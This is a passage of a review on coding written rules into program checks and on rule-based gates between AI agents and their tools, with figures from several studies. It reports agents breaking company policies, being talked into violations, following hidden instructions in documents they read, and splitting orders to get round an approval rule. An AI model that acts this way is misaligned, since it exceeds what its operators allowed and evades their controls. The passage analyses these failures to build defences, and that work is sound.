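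The researchers treated each sentence of the two existing policies as a candidate requirement. They discarded statements that only gave information, concerned the wider system rather than the agent, or (in the medical policy) didn't fit the available tools. They then checked whether any of six kinds of symbolic guardrail (limits enforced by ordinary program logic) could enforce each remaining requirement, and discussed borderline cases until they agreed.

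| Policy | Candidates | In scope | Enforceable by program logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple checks. Most often, the program examines a tool call before it runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other simple methods are rejecting output in the wrong format, having the program itself ask the user to confirm, and sending a fixed message instead of one the model writes. The remaining five, all medical, needed rules about the order of actions or a way to track where information flows.

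Four kinds of requirement resisted:

- **Persona and style:** a medical assistant should stay neutral.
- **No made-up information:** the airline's agent should state only what the user or its tools have provided.
- **Procedure:** the agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense:** the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves open what counts as asking.

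Only the last of these closely resembles Hart's problem with vehicles in the park, so not all 33 of the remaining requirements are examples of open texture. The rule about made-up information is fairly clear, but a program can't easily compare free text with everything the agent has been told. The procedure rule is also clear, and Hong and colleagues say that a company could enforce it by splitting the booking between separate agents that work in sequence.

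The 74% figure mostly supports the case for runtime checking. For example, a program can't examine the ticket in a cancellation request until the agent makes the request. Similarly, only three of Kaptein and colleagues' eight sample policies could be checked before the agent started its task. The figure is also evidence against the broad claim that rules for agents depend mainly on judgement, at least in narrow jobs where the company has written the rules down.

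Hong and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because they may have missed some guardrails. But it includes ten of the 34 medical requirements for which they lacked the expertise to build the check, such as one that needs a list of the right dosage units for each medicine. An expert could supply these, but counting only the checks they built or found already in place gives 83 of 126, or 66%. The sample is also only three policies, two from benchmark designers and one from language models, so we can't tell from it what a hospital or an airline would require.

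### Rules written for coding agents

Developers do write real rules for agents, in instruction files that coding agents read before they start work. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected 84 such files from 64 popular software projects. AI agents split the text into statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. The files contained 1,361 policies:

| What an enforcer would have to look at | Share | Example |
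|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events together | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

Here, 83% of the policies concern something a program could observe, but a program could not necessarily enforce them as written. Only 26.4% of the observable policies, or about 22% of all the policies, name every command, file or pattern that the check would need. To enforce the rule about the test suite, for example, a program has to know which command runs the tests in that project. Some rules, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval, also depend on the current task.

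Rules about several events are the hardest to write out, because 95% of them depend on the project or the task. They are also more common here than in Hong and colleagues' policies, where only five of 93 enforceable requirements needed the more complex methods. Software development has many steps that must happen in order. Hong and colleagues also count a user's confirmation as a simple check, because the program can request it on the spot without a record of earlier events.

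### Security controls

Estimates for information security are older and lower. *Information Security Automation* (Montesino and Fenz, 2011) used the international standard ISO 27001 and the US catalogue NIST SP 800-53 to examine how many of the more than 130 controls that a company must manage could be automated. A follow-up paper, *SIEM-based framework for security controls automation* (Montesino, Fenz and Baluja, 2012), put the share at about 30% with existing hardware and software.

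A later figure is almost the same. *Integration of Security Standards in DevOps Pipelines* (Moyón, Soares and colleagues, 2021) divides a standard for developing secure industrial control systems into 160 activities. Existing tools could complete 31% of them, and 38% needed a person. For the remaining 31%, a tool could do part of the work or inform a person's decision, or the researchers thought automation was possible but found no tool. Testing and installing updates were highly automatable, while writing security requirements and user guidelines was mostly or entirely manual.

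These studies measure whether a tool can do the work, not whether a program can check that someone has done it. Only a person can design a secure product, but a program can check that the design review has a signature and a date. Conversely, a tool can scan for vulnerabilities without establishing that the company fixes them.

The percentages also depend on which rules are counted. *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (2022) reports that a program could extract a working implementation for 63% of all the rules in the guides, or 96% of the "automatable" ones. Teuscher cites a FedRAMP 20x target of automated validation for more than 80% of requirements, but the programme has new indicators, so meeting the target wouldn't show that 80% of the old controls were checkable.

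### Building codes

Building codes are a good test for checking in advance because architects make detailed digital models, which a program can check before construction. *A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier estimates of the share of requirements that a computer could interpret. These range from 14% for South Korean design briefs to 47% for British healthcare buildings, with 19.7% for fire safety in English and Welsh homes and 32.6% for the International Building Code.

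Their own study sorts the clauses of Chinese codes with a trained language model. A clause scores 1 point if the digital model of the building contains the necessary data, such as the height of a wall, or lets a program calculate it, such as the distance between two exits. It scores half a point if the program also needs specialist knowledge or an outside table. Definitions and rules on construction and maintenance score zero, as does general guidance, such as the clause that doors and windows "should meet the requirements for use".

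The average for 26 basic codes was 34.4%. This is an average score, so a code made up entirely of half-point clauses would get 50%, though Zheng and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of clauses a computer could interpret. Fire protection scored highest, at up to 58.6%, and rules for "intelligent" building systems scored lowest, at about 11%.

In one fire code, the share of checkable sentences depends heavily on the scoring. Of its 1,004 sentences, the model put 473 in the easy classes, 276 in the half-point classes and 255 in the hard ones. The checkable share is 47% if only easy sentences count, 61% under the points system, and 75% if everything except the hard sentences counts. The labels also don't reliably predict what a program can do. The researchers ran a program that converts sentences into formal rules, and it succeeded on 679 of the 1,004. The counts imply that about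 140 of those were labelled hard.

### Why the percentages don't line up

| Subject | What counts as one item | What a "yes" means | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agent policies | A requirement on the agent | Program logic could enforce it | 74% |
| Instructions for coding agents | A policy statement | A program could observe what it concerns | 83% |
| Security controls, 2012 | A control | Existing tools could automate it | About 30% |
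| Secure development, 2021 | An activity | An existing tool could complete it | 31% |
| Chinese building codes | A clause, scored 0, ½ or 1 | The building model holds the data, in full or in part | 34% |

The AI-agent and building-code studies selected sentences differently, so this table doesn't show that rules for AI agents are more than twice as checkable as building codes. Hong and colleagues dropped sentences that only give information, while the building study kept definitions and gave them no points. If Hong and colleagues had kept every candidate, their figure would fall from 74% to 41% (93 of 226). They also chose policies that already had verifiable requirements and set aside the 85% of benchmarks that had none.

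The counts also depend on the size of the item being classified, because a rule with many conditions needs a person to check it if even one condition is vague. Better message formats could therefore make most of HIPAA's conditions checkable, but few of its clauses checkable in full.

Even in the purchasing company's short policy, the percentage of rules a program could enforce depends on how the rules are counted. A program could enforce rules 1 to 4, or four out of six (67%). If the company splits rule 5 in two, the share becomes five out of seven (71%). If it then leaves out rule 6 because it considers fairness a goal rather than a rule, the share rises to five out of six (83%), though the managers still have to decide what is fair.

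## Whether the coded rule still says what the written rule said

A solver, a gate or an auditor's script can only test the coded version of a rule. If that version differs from the written rule, the company can pass the check while breaking the rule. A count of checkable rules therefore assumes that the coded versions match the written ones. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, explain that people once saw coding a law as largely literal translation, and that recent research questions this view. One way to find out how far coded versions stray from the written rule is to have several people code the same rule.

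### One speed limit, 52 programs

Programmers can code even a simple rule in very different ways. A speed limit only requires comparing two numbers. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues had 52 programmers automate the enforcement of speed limits on a single commute. The programmers worked separately but used the same data, which gave the limits along the route and the speeds a car's on-board computer had recorded over about an hour. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the number of tickets their programs issued ranged from none to one for every recorded speed above the limit.

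One group of programmers had to enforce the letter of the law, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) contrasts with enforcing its intent. Another group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that some students, particularly in the "letter" group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Officers usually tolerate 5 or 10 miles an hour above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues say in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could have received over 500 tickets in the hour, on a route with at most two police cars on a given day.

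Much of the difference came from questions that no one had to answer while people enforced speeding laws. For example, if the limit is 50 miles an hour and a car records speeds of 49, 52, 53, 50, 54, 58, 52 and 49, do consecutive measurements above the limit count as one offence or several?

| How the programmer understands the law | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each speed above the limit | 5 |
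| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| The same, but tolerating up to 5 miles an hour over | 1 |
| The same, but tolerating up to 10 miles an hour over | 0 |

All four programs are free of contradictions, and none of them tickets a driver who stayed within the limit. A tool used to prove that drivers within the limit are never ticketed would therefore approve all four.

The researchers recommended writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. A specification can make the programs agree, but its writer still has to choose a row of the table, and the data doesn't determine which one. The car exceeded the limit on hills even when the driver had set the cruise control to the limit, which is a good reason to allow some tolerance but doesn't show how much.

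### Encoding the same copyright law

Lawyers might agree more than the programmers in that experiment, who had no legal training. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including one for research or study. At the start of the second week they met for two hours to agree on the main terms, then worked separately on three other sections.

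Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, ran a similar exercise with two groups of four students in Dhaka, Bangladesh. They taught the students a fixed method for picking out the terms in a sentence and turning them into rules. The groups encoded three sections while the researchers monitored them, then five more on their own.

Both studies measured how many terms (yes/no statements such as "copyright subsists in the work") and rules the coders had in common. They first counted only items with identical wording, then counted again after removing superficial differences. Witt and colleagues did this by tidying names and grammar and repairing rules that wouldn't run, while Bhuiyan and colleagues matched items with the same meaning.

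| Study and conditions | Terms, identical | Terms, after matching | Rules, identical | Rules, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, unmonitored | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, monitored | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

The coders disagreed less than the low figures suggest. One provision gives the owner of certain works, "other than a computer program", the right to rent out recordings of them. One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program", and another wrote a general rule with a separate exception. The two look different but have the same effect. A more useful test would compare the answers the encodings give, as a solver does with two versions of an access policy.

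Other differences did affect the meaning. The exception for research or study lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders wrote this as an obligation to consider those matters. The third left out the obligation, so the program concludes that the decision-maker has considered them even if the decision-maker ignored the list.

The highest figures also need caution because the same researchers monitored both groups in Dhaka and may have steered them towards the same interpretation. The monitored and unmonitored sections were different, and some may have been easier. Agreement also doesn't show that the rules are accurate, since coders who settle the terms together can all repeat the same mistake. Both studies are small, but they suggest that even trained people working alone from the same text rarely produce the same rules.

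### A wrong calculation applied to everyone

OECD's *Consultation on the Digital Provision of Law* (2026) still lists inconsistent implementation among the problems governments face. A single official version of each law in code would prevent some of these differences, but any error in it would affect everyone.

The software behind Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, did not always apply the written rule. Benefits depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, but the software could spread their yearly income evenly over all 26 fortnights. For someone who had worked for only part of the year, this averaging could produce a debt they did not owe.

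In a simplified example, a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. Someone claims it for 13 fortnights while they have no income, then stops when they find a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | 0 | 1,000 dollars |
| Benefit due each fortnight | 500 dollars | 50 dollars |
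| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 6,500 dollars | 650 dollars |
| Benefit received | 6,500 dollars | 6,500 dollars |
| Debt | 0 | 5,850 dollars |

Witt and colleagues report that legal errors in the system led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, and that the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

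The arithmetic in the right-hand column is correct. The averaging was part of the software's design, so testing the software against that design would have found nothing wrong, but working through one casual worker's payslips under the law would have exposed the error.

### Rules that language models write

Language models can draft rules much faster than people can read them, so it matters which of the models' mistakes a program can catch. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' compiler for agents' gates, uses a language model in only one of its four steps. The model drafts candidate rules several times, and the compiler discards those that appear in too few of the drafts. Ordinary program logic then checks the remaining candidates against the descriptions of the agent's tools, looking for rules that block the tool needed to satisfy them, refer to information the tool doesn't receive, have conditions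 that can never hold, or restrict the wrong kind of tool.

The login rule that blocked the login tools was a fault of the first kind. Another candidate rule required the customer to confirm the use of eight tools that only look up information, so the agent would have needed permission to check whether a flight was on time. Some candidates relied on tools that didn't exist.

Only 10 of the airline's 79 candidates and 5 of the retailer's 53 survived. These defects, found in 37% of the airline's candidates and 13% of the retailer's, account for less than half of the losses. Without the checks, most of the rules in each gate would not have worked. A much larger model also made such mistakes, with six of its 91 candidates referring to information the tool didn't receive. Rejecting a faulty rule keeps it from doing harm but leaves that part of the policy unenforced unless another rule covers it.

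These checks can't determine which of two workable readings the airline intended. Its policy requires the customer to confirm changes to a booking, but Yu and colleagues found that this requirement could be read strictly or as allowing one confirmation for a batch of changes. Of the changes made by an agent without a gate, 66% broke the policy on the strict reading and 37% on the looser one. In a separate test on travel bookings, a rule that had passed the checks let through a forbidden calendar entry because its condition was weaker than the written clause.

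Vatsa and colleagues try to settle such questions before the policy is coded. Their system, AutoCedar, has a language model break the requirements into small pieces, each tied to a sentence of the original document. A reviewer approves the pieces one at a time, and the system calculates from them which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model writes the Cedar policy only after these limits are set. A solver then checks the policy against the limits and returns any counterexample to the model, which tries again but cannot change the limits.

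In the album-sharing example, one sentence lets band members download any track, and the next reads "The producer may also download any track". A careless reader could take this to mean that a band member must also be the producer. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted downloaders is complete, the system also asks the reviewer. The reviewer may be a person or another model.

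The researchers tested AutoCedar on 200 cases that had a reference policy. Its policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Another test, based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management, used 316 requests. AutoCedar decided 268 of them correctly, and direct generation decided 109 correctly. Direct generation could express 253 of the requests, so missing vocabulary does not explain most of its errors.

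Breaking the text into small pieces helps. But AutoCedar also succeeded on all 221 tasks in which the researchers supplied the limits themselves. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that deriving the right formal target from the text is now harder than writing a policy to meet it. Some of the 22 mismatches may also reflect gaps in the requirements, because the system accepts either outcome where the text doesn't specify one.

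### Replaying old runs

A company that already has recordings of its agent at work can run the new rules over them to see which actions the gate would have blocked. Yu and colleagues do this with recordings of runs in which an agent with no gate completed its task. They flag any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a particular tool in those runs.

During development, this caught a rule that passed every static check but blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs. The same condition blocked no calls when attached to another tool, so the condition was usable and the fix was to detach it from the first tool only.

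In the airline and retail tests, no rule reached the 90% threshold. The closest refused five of six calls, too few to conclude much from, and one rule applied to a tool that never appeared in a successful run. Yu and colleagues describe the outcome as a screening result, not a certificate.

Mondl and colleagues used replay to evaluate rules that a language model had written in Cedar for a medical-records agent. They started from the 88 requirements that Hong and colleagues had prepared with language models, and added some constraints from that group's software. They used a program to check the drafts for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and another language model to check whether the drafts matched the original text. They then replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, 300 runs for each of three setups.

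| How the recorded agent worked | Runs that tried to write data | Of those, runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sent web requests directly | 89 | 89 |
| Used purpose-built tools | 84 | 79 |
| Used those tools with Hong and colleagues' limits | 86 | 85 |

Mondl and colleagues present the high share of blocked runs as a strength, because their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 requirements that Hong and colleagues coded. They may be right. Two rules caused the most blocks. One requires the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with before it writes anything, and the other requires confirmation. If the recorded agents never did either, blocking them was correct.

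However, a single rule that forbade all writes would have scored even higher. The two rules each fired 416 times, as one would expect if both blocked every attempted write. The researchers measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether an agent could still do its job, so the figures don't show whether a doctor's order would get through if the agent restated the patient's name and got a confirmation. The researchers do warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too often.

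Replay also can't show what an agent would do after a block. The agent might ask for confirmation and try again, give up, or look for another tool, so anything recorded after the first blocked action no longer shows how the run would have gone.

A better test would pair each recording with a compliant version. For the purchasing company's rule 3, one run would send a 6,200-euro order without approval and the other the same order with approval. The gate should block only the first. If it blocks both, the rule is probably wrong or isn't receiving the record of the approval.

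### Which mistakes each check can find

Suppose a model drafts five versions of rule 3, which requires recorded approval for orders above 5,000 euros. Each has a different fault.

| Draft | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a large order until a manager approves it, and blocks approval until the order has gone out | No large order can ever go out | A static check of the rules together |
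| Looks up a field called `total`, but orders have only `amount` | The rule can't work | A static check against the schema |
| Requires approval at 5,000 euros or more | An order for exactly 5,000 waits needlessly | A test with an order for exactly 5,000 |
| Accepts any approval the manager gave that day | One approval releases several orders | A test with an approval for a different order |
| Ignores delivery charges | An order for 4,900 euros plus 200 for delivery goes out without approval | Asking whoever is responsible for the rule |

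The last three drafts are consistent and usable, so a tool that looks only for contradictions and unusable rules will pass them. A solver could expose the errors in the third and fourth by comparing them with a correct version, but someone would have to write that version. If two people, or two different models, encode the rule separately, the solver can look for an order for which the two versions give different results. A manager can then decide that one case without reading any code. The method fails if both versions contain the same mistake, such as leaving out delivery.

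Tests have a similar weakness when the same source supplies the rule and the expected answers. Yu and colleagues describe another system that rewrites its code until it passes tests that a language model derived from examples. If the model treats delivery charges as excluded, its tests will probably exclude them too. The system's developers scored the final code on 61 separate tests that people had written. For legislation, Witt and colleagues recommend building tests from decided court cases, where a judge has already supplied the answer, but they had tried this only in a preliminary way.

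Lawyers can find misreadings that no test covers, provided they can follow the code. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos point out that legal experts need to validate formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. The lawyers who checked part of DAPRECO, the formal version of the GDPR, missed a timing error. AutoCedar's reviewers see a plain-English version of each condition next to the sentence it came from, which is much easier to judge. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that approving every piece doesn't prove that the pieces are right.

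Witt and colleagues have the coder read a provision in the context of the whole act, then consider its purpose and, if the meaning is still unclear, the courts' rules of interpretation. This can reveal problems that don't show in a single sentence. For example, the Copyright Act says that the matters to consider when deciding whether someone authorized an infringement "include" three things. A program that checks only those three wrongly treats the list as complete. The research assistants could mark such places for human attention, but they couldn't list the missing items.

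Even a careful legal review gives only an interpretation of a provision. Australian courts can rule only when someone has an actual right, duty or liability at stake, so a government can't ask them to approve its code in advance. A court may later interpret the provision differently, and someone then has to change the code.

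## What rule-based gates do for AI agents

Once a company trusts the coded version of its rules, it can put them in a gate between the agent and its tools. The language model inside an agent only produces text. A separate program reads the text, recognises a request such as "send this order", and calls the tool. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, controls belong at the tool call because the model can't affect the outside world in any other way. Rules in the agent's prompt are weaker, partly because a document the agent reads may contain instructions that contradict them.

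AWS's gate blocks every call that no rule permits. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gate leaves out any that the rules would always deny, so the model never tries to use them.

### Which facts the gate can trust

A gate receives the tool's name, the call's arguments and the caller's identity, and some gates also store facts from earlier events. How far the gate can rely on each fact depends on who supplied it. In one of AWS's examples, a retailer gives bulk discounts only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The model supplies the number of items, but this does no harm because the tool will act on the same number the gate checked.

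A gate shouldn't rely on the agent to report what other people have done. If the purchasing company's order tool had a field called `approved`, the agent might fill in "yes" because it had lost track, or because a supplier claimed in a document that the manager had agreed. Yu and colleagues avoid this by taking facts only from tool results and user messages.

Hong and colleagues are less strict about this. To ensure that customers cancel only their own tickets, they added a user ID to the cancellation tool, and their gate compares it with the ticket owner's ID. But the agent fills in the user ID, so an agent that copied the owner's ID from the ticket could cancel anybody's flight. Taking the ID from the customer's login would fix this.

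User messages are good evidence of what the user wants, but a buyer writing "my manager said yes" doesn't prove that the manager approved. The messages are also in ordinary language, which simple programs handle badly. In some tests, Yu and colleagues' gate checked whether the user had asked for a change by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay". It blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on the list.

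### One order, three checks

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes a 6,200-euro order to an approved vendor, and a manager has approved this order in the company's system. The company has already ordered 15,000 euros' worth from the same vendor that day.

| Check | Facts it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static permission check | The permissions of the agent's account | Pass: the account may send orders and doesn't hold both powers in rule 1 |
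| Gate with current data | The proposed order and today's list of approved vendors | Pass on rule 2; can't settle rule 3 |
| Gate with history | The same, plus recorded approvals and the day's orders | Pass on rule 3; block under rule 4, because the total would be 21,200 euros |

The static check gives the same result for every order, whatever its size or vendor. The gate with current data would stop an order to a vendor that someone had removed from the list that morning. This gate receives the order's amount but not whether anyone has approved it, so it would have to block every order above 5,000 euros unless the application stored approvals where the gate could look them up. Only the gate with history can add up the day's orders.

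The gate then returns the reason for the block, and the agent can wait until the next day to order. It could also order 5,000 euros' worth immediately, which brings the total to exactly 20,000, and the rest the next day. Splitting the order is harmless here because the manager has approved the whole purchase. But the agent could split an unapproved 6,200-euro order the same way, and neither part would need approval under rule 3. To stop this, the company would need another rule that counts related orders together.

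### Rules about one call at a time

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule names a tool and limits its arguments. For example, a rule can let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes new rules for every task and revises them as the agent learns more.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules that also allow these actions. A solver then compares the new rules with the old ones, much as Cedar's tools compare two versions of a policy. If the new rules allow nothing extra, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval, as 6% of the updates did in one set of tests. Although the solver runs during a live task, it works as a static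 check because it considers every call the rules could allow.

The user's request doesn't always contain enough information for the model to write a good rule. When Yu and colleagues tested Progent on banking tasks, it had trouble with requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". That request doesn't name the recipient, so the model can't write a rule that limits payments to the right account. A company can add fixed rules that the rules for a task can't override.

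Amazon's AgentCore also checks one call at a time, using Cedar rules that the company writes or has a model draft. The Dogwood extension adds conditions about earlier events. For checks that need more than the call itself, a company can run its own code before or after each call (HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Since June 2026 the gate has also supported Amazon's Guardrails, which use trained models to screen content (Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026)). In December AWS previewed Greenlight, another product for checking agents against rules (KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*).

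### Rules about the whole trace

A series of calls can break a rule even when each call is allowed on its own. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example from self-driving car software. An agent estimated how the camera had moved, used the estimate to pick out moving objects in a video, and checked that the final file had the right format. The rules required validating the motion estimate before any other step used it, but the agent skipped this. The final file passed its format check, but the car would be planning its route from unverified data.

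VIGIL records an agent's tool calls as a trace, follows values from one call to the next, and uses a solver to check each new call against the rules. On 152 recorded runs, it detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver is exact, so the mistakes probably arise when VIGIL translates written requirements and raw tool calls into logic.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records a graph of which events may have influenced which others. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and sensitive data, however many steps lie between them. FORGE treats everything in the model's context as a possible influence on what it writes next. This is the safe approach, but like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, it also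 blocks harmless messages. If the purchasing company used FORGE to keep supplier A's quote from supplier B, an agent that had read the quote couldn't ask B for a delivery date. The company could avoid this by using a separate agent for each supplier.

FORGE, as Palumbo and colleagues now describe it, can enforce rules that depend on earlier events, and Hong and colleagues say that AgentSpec can restrict the order of calls. Li and colleagues, who refer to FORGE by its earlier name, PCAS, claim instead that both systems check single actions and can't enforce rules that depend on earlier events. Yu and colleagues report that when a language model wrote AgentSpec's rules for agents that control physical devices, about 96% of the cases the rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules missed 29% of the unsafe cases.

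### Proving the gate's code correct

VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, has a language model write the policy as Python code. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets a formal contract, and the model revises the code until the proof succeeds. The proof gives a stronger guarantee than Yu and colleagues' own checks, but someone has to write a contract for each policy. A language model also supplies the code's inputs each time the agent acts. If it misread 6,200 euros as 620, the code would let the order through even though it meets its contract.

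| Design | What a rule can depend on | What happens before the rules take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and its arguments | A model writes rules for the task, and a solver checks whether updates add permissions |
| Cedar in AgentCore | The caller's identity, the tool and its arguments | A solver looks for contradictions and rules with no effect |
| NOMOS | The call, plus facts from tool results and user messages | A program checks that each rule can work with the available tools |
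| FORGE | Every event that may have influenced the call | People can check the rules for contradictions and redundancy |
| VIGIL | The order of calls and the values passed between them | The system translates written requirements into formal rules |
| VeriGuard | Whatever inputs the policy code accepts | A verifier proves that the code meets its contract |

All these designs depend on knowing what a tool really does. A tool described as a weather service might also copy files. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) therefore examines each tool's description, its behaviour in a trial run and sometimes its source code before an agent may use it. Its rules correctly classified 14 of 16 tools, half of which contained hidden harmful behaviour. A second set of rules checks each call during a task, because a call that is fine in one task may be unsafe in another. Internet access is reasonable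 for a weather query but risky just after the agent has read private files.

### How much gates reduce violations

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written policies. The agent handled 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the gate. The researchers then checked the recordings against a separate set of handwritten rules, to avoid judging the gate by its own rules.

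| | Changes made | Changes that broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) |
| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 (6.9%) |

With the gate, the airline agent completed only a third as many changes, such as bookings and cancellations, as it did without the gate. Counting the 226 attempts the gate refused, the agent tried to make about 342 changes, almost as many as without the gate, so the drop came from the refusals rather than from a more careful agent. In retail, the number of completed changes hardly fell, so the lower violation rate there didn't come from the agent doing less.

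Most of the remaining violations come from gaps in the coded rules. In retail, 21 of the 40 involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one of which covers which card a refund may go to. Another 14 involved the rule that customers must confirm changes, mostly because the gate didn't apply it to the tool that changes a customer's address. The true violation rates may be higher than the table shows, because breaches of a clause aren't counted if the hand-written rules also leave it out.

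The hand-written rules can also contain the same mistakes as the gate. Under the airline's policy, basic economy passengers can't change their flights, but they can upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights. The gate blocked these upgrades, and the hand-written rules likewise counted 10 legitimate upgrade attempts among the 234 violations. Removing them lowers the violation rate without a gate only to 63.5%, so the main result stands.

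Hong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a corrected version of the airline tasks. To count violations by agents without a gate, they ran the gate's checks in the background and recorded what it would have blocked. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with at least one violation from 52% to 20%, without any gate. The GPT-5 figure could be as high as 30%, because in another 10% of its runs the researchers couldn't tell whether a violation had occurred.

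Without a gate, a GPT-5 voice assistant for cars broke its rules in 21% of runs, and a GPT-5 medical-records agent did so in 23%. When simulated users tried to talk the medical agent into breaking a rule, its rate rose to 62%. With the gate, all these figures were zero, but this was guaranteed because the same checks both blocked and counted violations. The experiment covers only rules that program logic can enforce, which Hong and colleagues put at 74% of the requirements.

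### Whether the agent still gets its work done

A gate also has to let the agent do its ordinary work, and results on this vary widely. The last five rows of this table come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal tasks that tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. These figures are for runs without such instructions.

| Tasks | Study | Success without gate | Success with gate |
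|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | Hong and colleagues | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Hong and colleagues | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | Hong and colleagues | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | Hong and colleagues | 59% | 67% |
| Airline | Yu and colleagues | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | Yu and colleagues | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Airline | Palumbo and colleagues | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail | Palumbo and colleagues | 86.3% | 87.4% |
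| All AgentDojo tasks | Palumbo and colleagues | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Travel | Yu and colleagues | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | Yu and colleagues | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | Yu and colleagues | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team messaging | Yu and colleagues | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Hong and colleagues' two airline results are not statistically significant, and neither are Yu and colleagues' results for retail, travel and banking. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the gain is significant only for succeeding four times out of four, which the agent would do on 34% of tasks with the gate and 21% without it.

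Palumbo and colleagues found both a gain and a loss with the same system, so the choice of gate can't fully explain the difference. The tasks and the rules matter more. Some customers in the airline tasks ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent that grants the refund fails the task, so a gate that blocks the refund can turn a failure into a success.

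Another of Yu and colleagues' airline tests shows how strong this effect can be. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, although the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. It therefore changed nothing in at least 89 of its 117 successful runs, so stopping a careless agent from acting is often enough to pass this benchmark.

AgentDojo's tasks are different because the agent often has to act on something it has read. A user might ask it to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. Yu and colleagues' gate lets the agent open a link or message a channel only if the user has named it, which stops hidden instructions from redirecting the agent. But the user never gave the address of Bob's article, so the gate can't distinguish it from a malicious link and blocks it. In banking, most payments go to someone the user has named or paid before,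 so a similar rule blocks fewer legitimate actions.

An early version of the gate had a messaging rule that never took effect because it checked for a field that the tools didn't have. When Yu and colleagues fixed the rule, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 runs to none, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57% to 14%.

Part of this loss comes from the benchmark's design, because AgentDojo's simulated users give one instruction and can't answer questions. In a real office, the agent could ask "Shall I open the link in Bob's post?", and the user's answer could supply what the gate requires. Answering would take the user some time, but a failed task would be much worse. However, AWS warns that people get tired of approving too many actions.

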